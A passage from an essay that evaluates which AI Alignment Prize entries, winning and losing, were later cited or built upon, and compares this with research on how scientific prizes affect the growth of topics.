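| Demski and Garrabrant | $7,500 | *Embedded Agency* | Cited by others | Meulemans and colleagues, 2025 |
| Carey | $2,500 | Problems with corrigibility | Continued by the author | Paper with Everitt, 2023 |
| Wei Dai | $2,500 | Two posts on human safety problems | Unclear | |
| Ruthenis | $11,000 | How goals form in training | Unclear | |
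| De Sousa | $6,000 | Agents with checkable explanations | Unclear | |
| De Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting human values | Continued by the author | Paper, 2025 |
| Nelson | $6,000 | Making shutdown useful to the agent | Unclear | |
| Perez and colleagues | $6,000 | Tests written by language models | Relied on by others | Panickssery and colleagues, 2024 |

Nine awards have no obvious successor in writing. They may have influenced people through discussion, so "unclear" is a fairer label than "no visible follow-up".

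In the AI Alignment Prize, all five awards of $5,000 or more went to entries that other people later cited or relied on. Only one of the 12 smaller awards, Baumann's, clearly went to such an entry. The judges may have been good at recognising promising work, or the larger awards may have brought it more attention. The 2023 results don't show this pattern. Perez and colleagues shared one of the smaller final prizes, but their tests have been used far more than Ruthenis's $11,000 entry.

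People mostly reused parts that they could use without the rest of the entry, such as four labels, a formula for a penalty, a test problem or a set of questions. Part of a design for a safe AI system is harder to reuse, especially if the judges doubted the whole design.

### Entries that won nothing

Several losing entries also stayed in use, which makes the table weaker evidence for the value of prizes. In the second round, Manheim entered the paper he wrote with Garrabrant, and it won nothing. The judges had already paid $5,000 for the underlying taxonomy, so they may have seen little reason to pay again. But machine learning researchers found the taxonomy through this paper, and it is the version that Gao and colleagues cite.

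In the second round, Oesterheld also entered *Robust Program Equilibrium*, a paper about programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. If two programs each try to simulate the other and copy what it does, the simulations never end. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying it. Each program in the chain then has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain is on average 20 programs long, and two copies always cooperate. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) extended the method to three or more players in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. So this paper has had about as much follow-up as the entry for which Oesterheld won $2,000.

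Stuart Armstrong won $3,000 in the same round for his posts on human values, but not for two papers he submitted. Both papers had come out before the round opened, which may have counted against them. One described the two Oracle designs for which he later ran his own $1,000 contest. The other, with Sören Mindermann, proved that nobody can work out what people want from their behaviour without making further assumptions. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. The second paper appeared at a leading machine learning conference that year. Gao and colleagues cite it when they explain, as a limitation of their experiments, that people's judgements may not match what they really want.

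In the third round, Armstrong entered posts on agents that can influence what they learn about their own reward. These won nothing either, but he and others developed the subject in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Online*. *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* sets that approach beside Everitt and Hutter's, which grew out of a first-prize entry. The two approaches are alternative treatments of much the same problem.

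Each of these five pieces had an author who won an AI Alignment Prize for something else, so they are a poor sample of the losing entries, most of which came from people who had not won one. But this also suggests that whether others build on a piece depends heavily on who wrote it. Garrabrant, Oesterheld and Armstrong produced work that lasted whether or not the judges paid for it. They had colleagues to discuss it with and time to continue it.

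### Do topics grow after a prize?

The best evidence that prizes can draw researchers to a subject comes from established sciences. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021) studied more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched topics associated with a prize to others in the same discipline that had grown similarly before the prize. Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than the matched ones and received 33% more citations. They also kept 55% more researchers and attracted 37% more new ones.

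The matching addresses the simplest objection, that prizes go to topics that are already growing fast. It can't account for everything a committee knows. If experts can tell that a topic is about to grow before the number of papers rises, they may give it a prize, and it may then grow for reasons unrelated to the prize.

The AI Alignment Prize resembles, in some ways, the prizes that did best in this study. Growth was greater when a prize rewarded recent work, belonged to a single discipline and came with money. But scientists already knew and respected many of the prizes in Jin and colleagues' study, while the AI Alignment Prize had existed for only two months when it made its first awards. The topics it rewarded also had very few papers. If a topic produces five papers a year, 40% growth means two more, which could easily be chance. And any effect on research into reward models would be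 hidden by the growth of language models, which gave companies their own reasons to study the subject.

AI Alignment Awards may have the records for a better comparison. If its first-round judges kept to the planned pass mark of 85, an entry that scored 83 should have been nearly as good as one that scored 87, but only the latter could win a prize. Someone could check which entrants on each side of the mark were still working on the problem a few years later. With 118 entries, there may be only a handful close enough to compare, but comparing them would show more about the effect of the money than the winners' later careers can.
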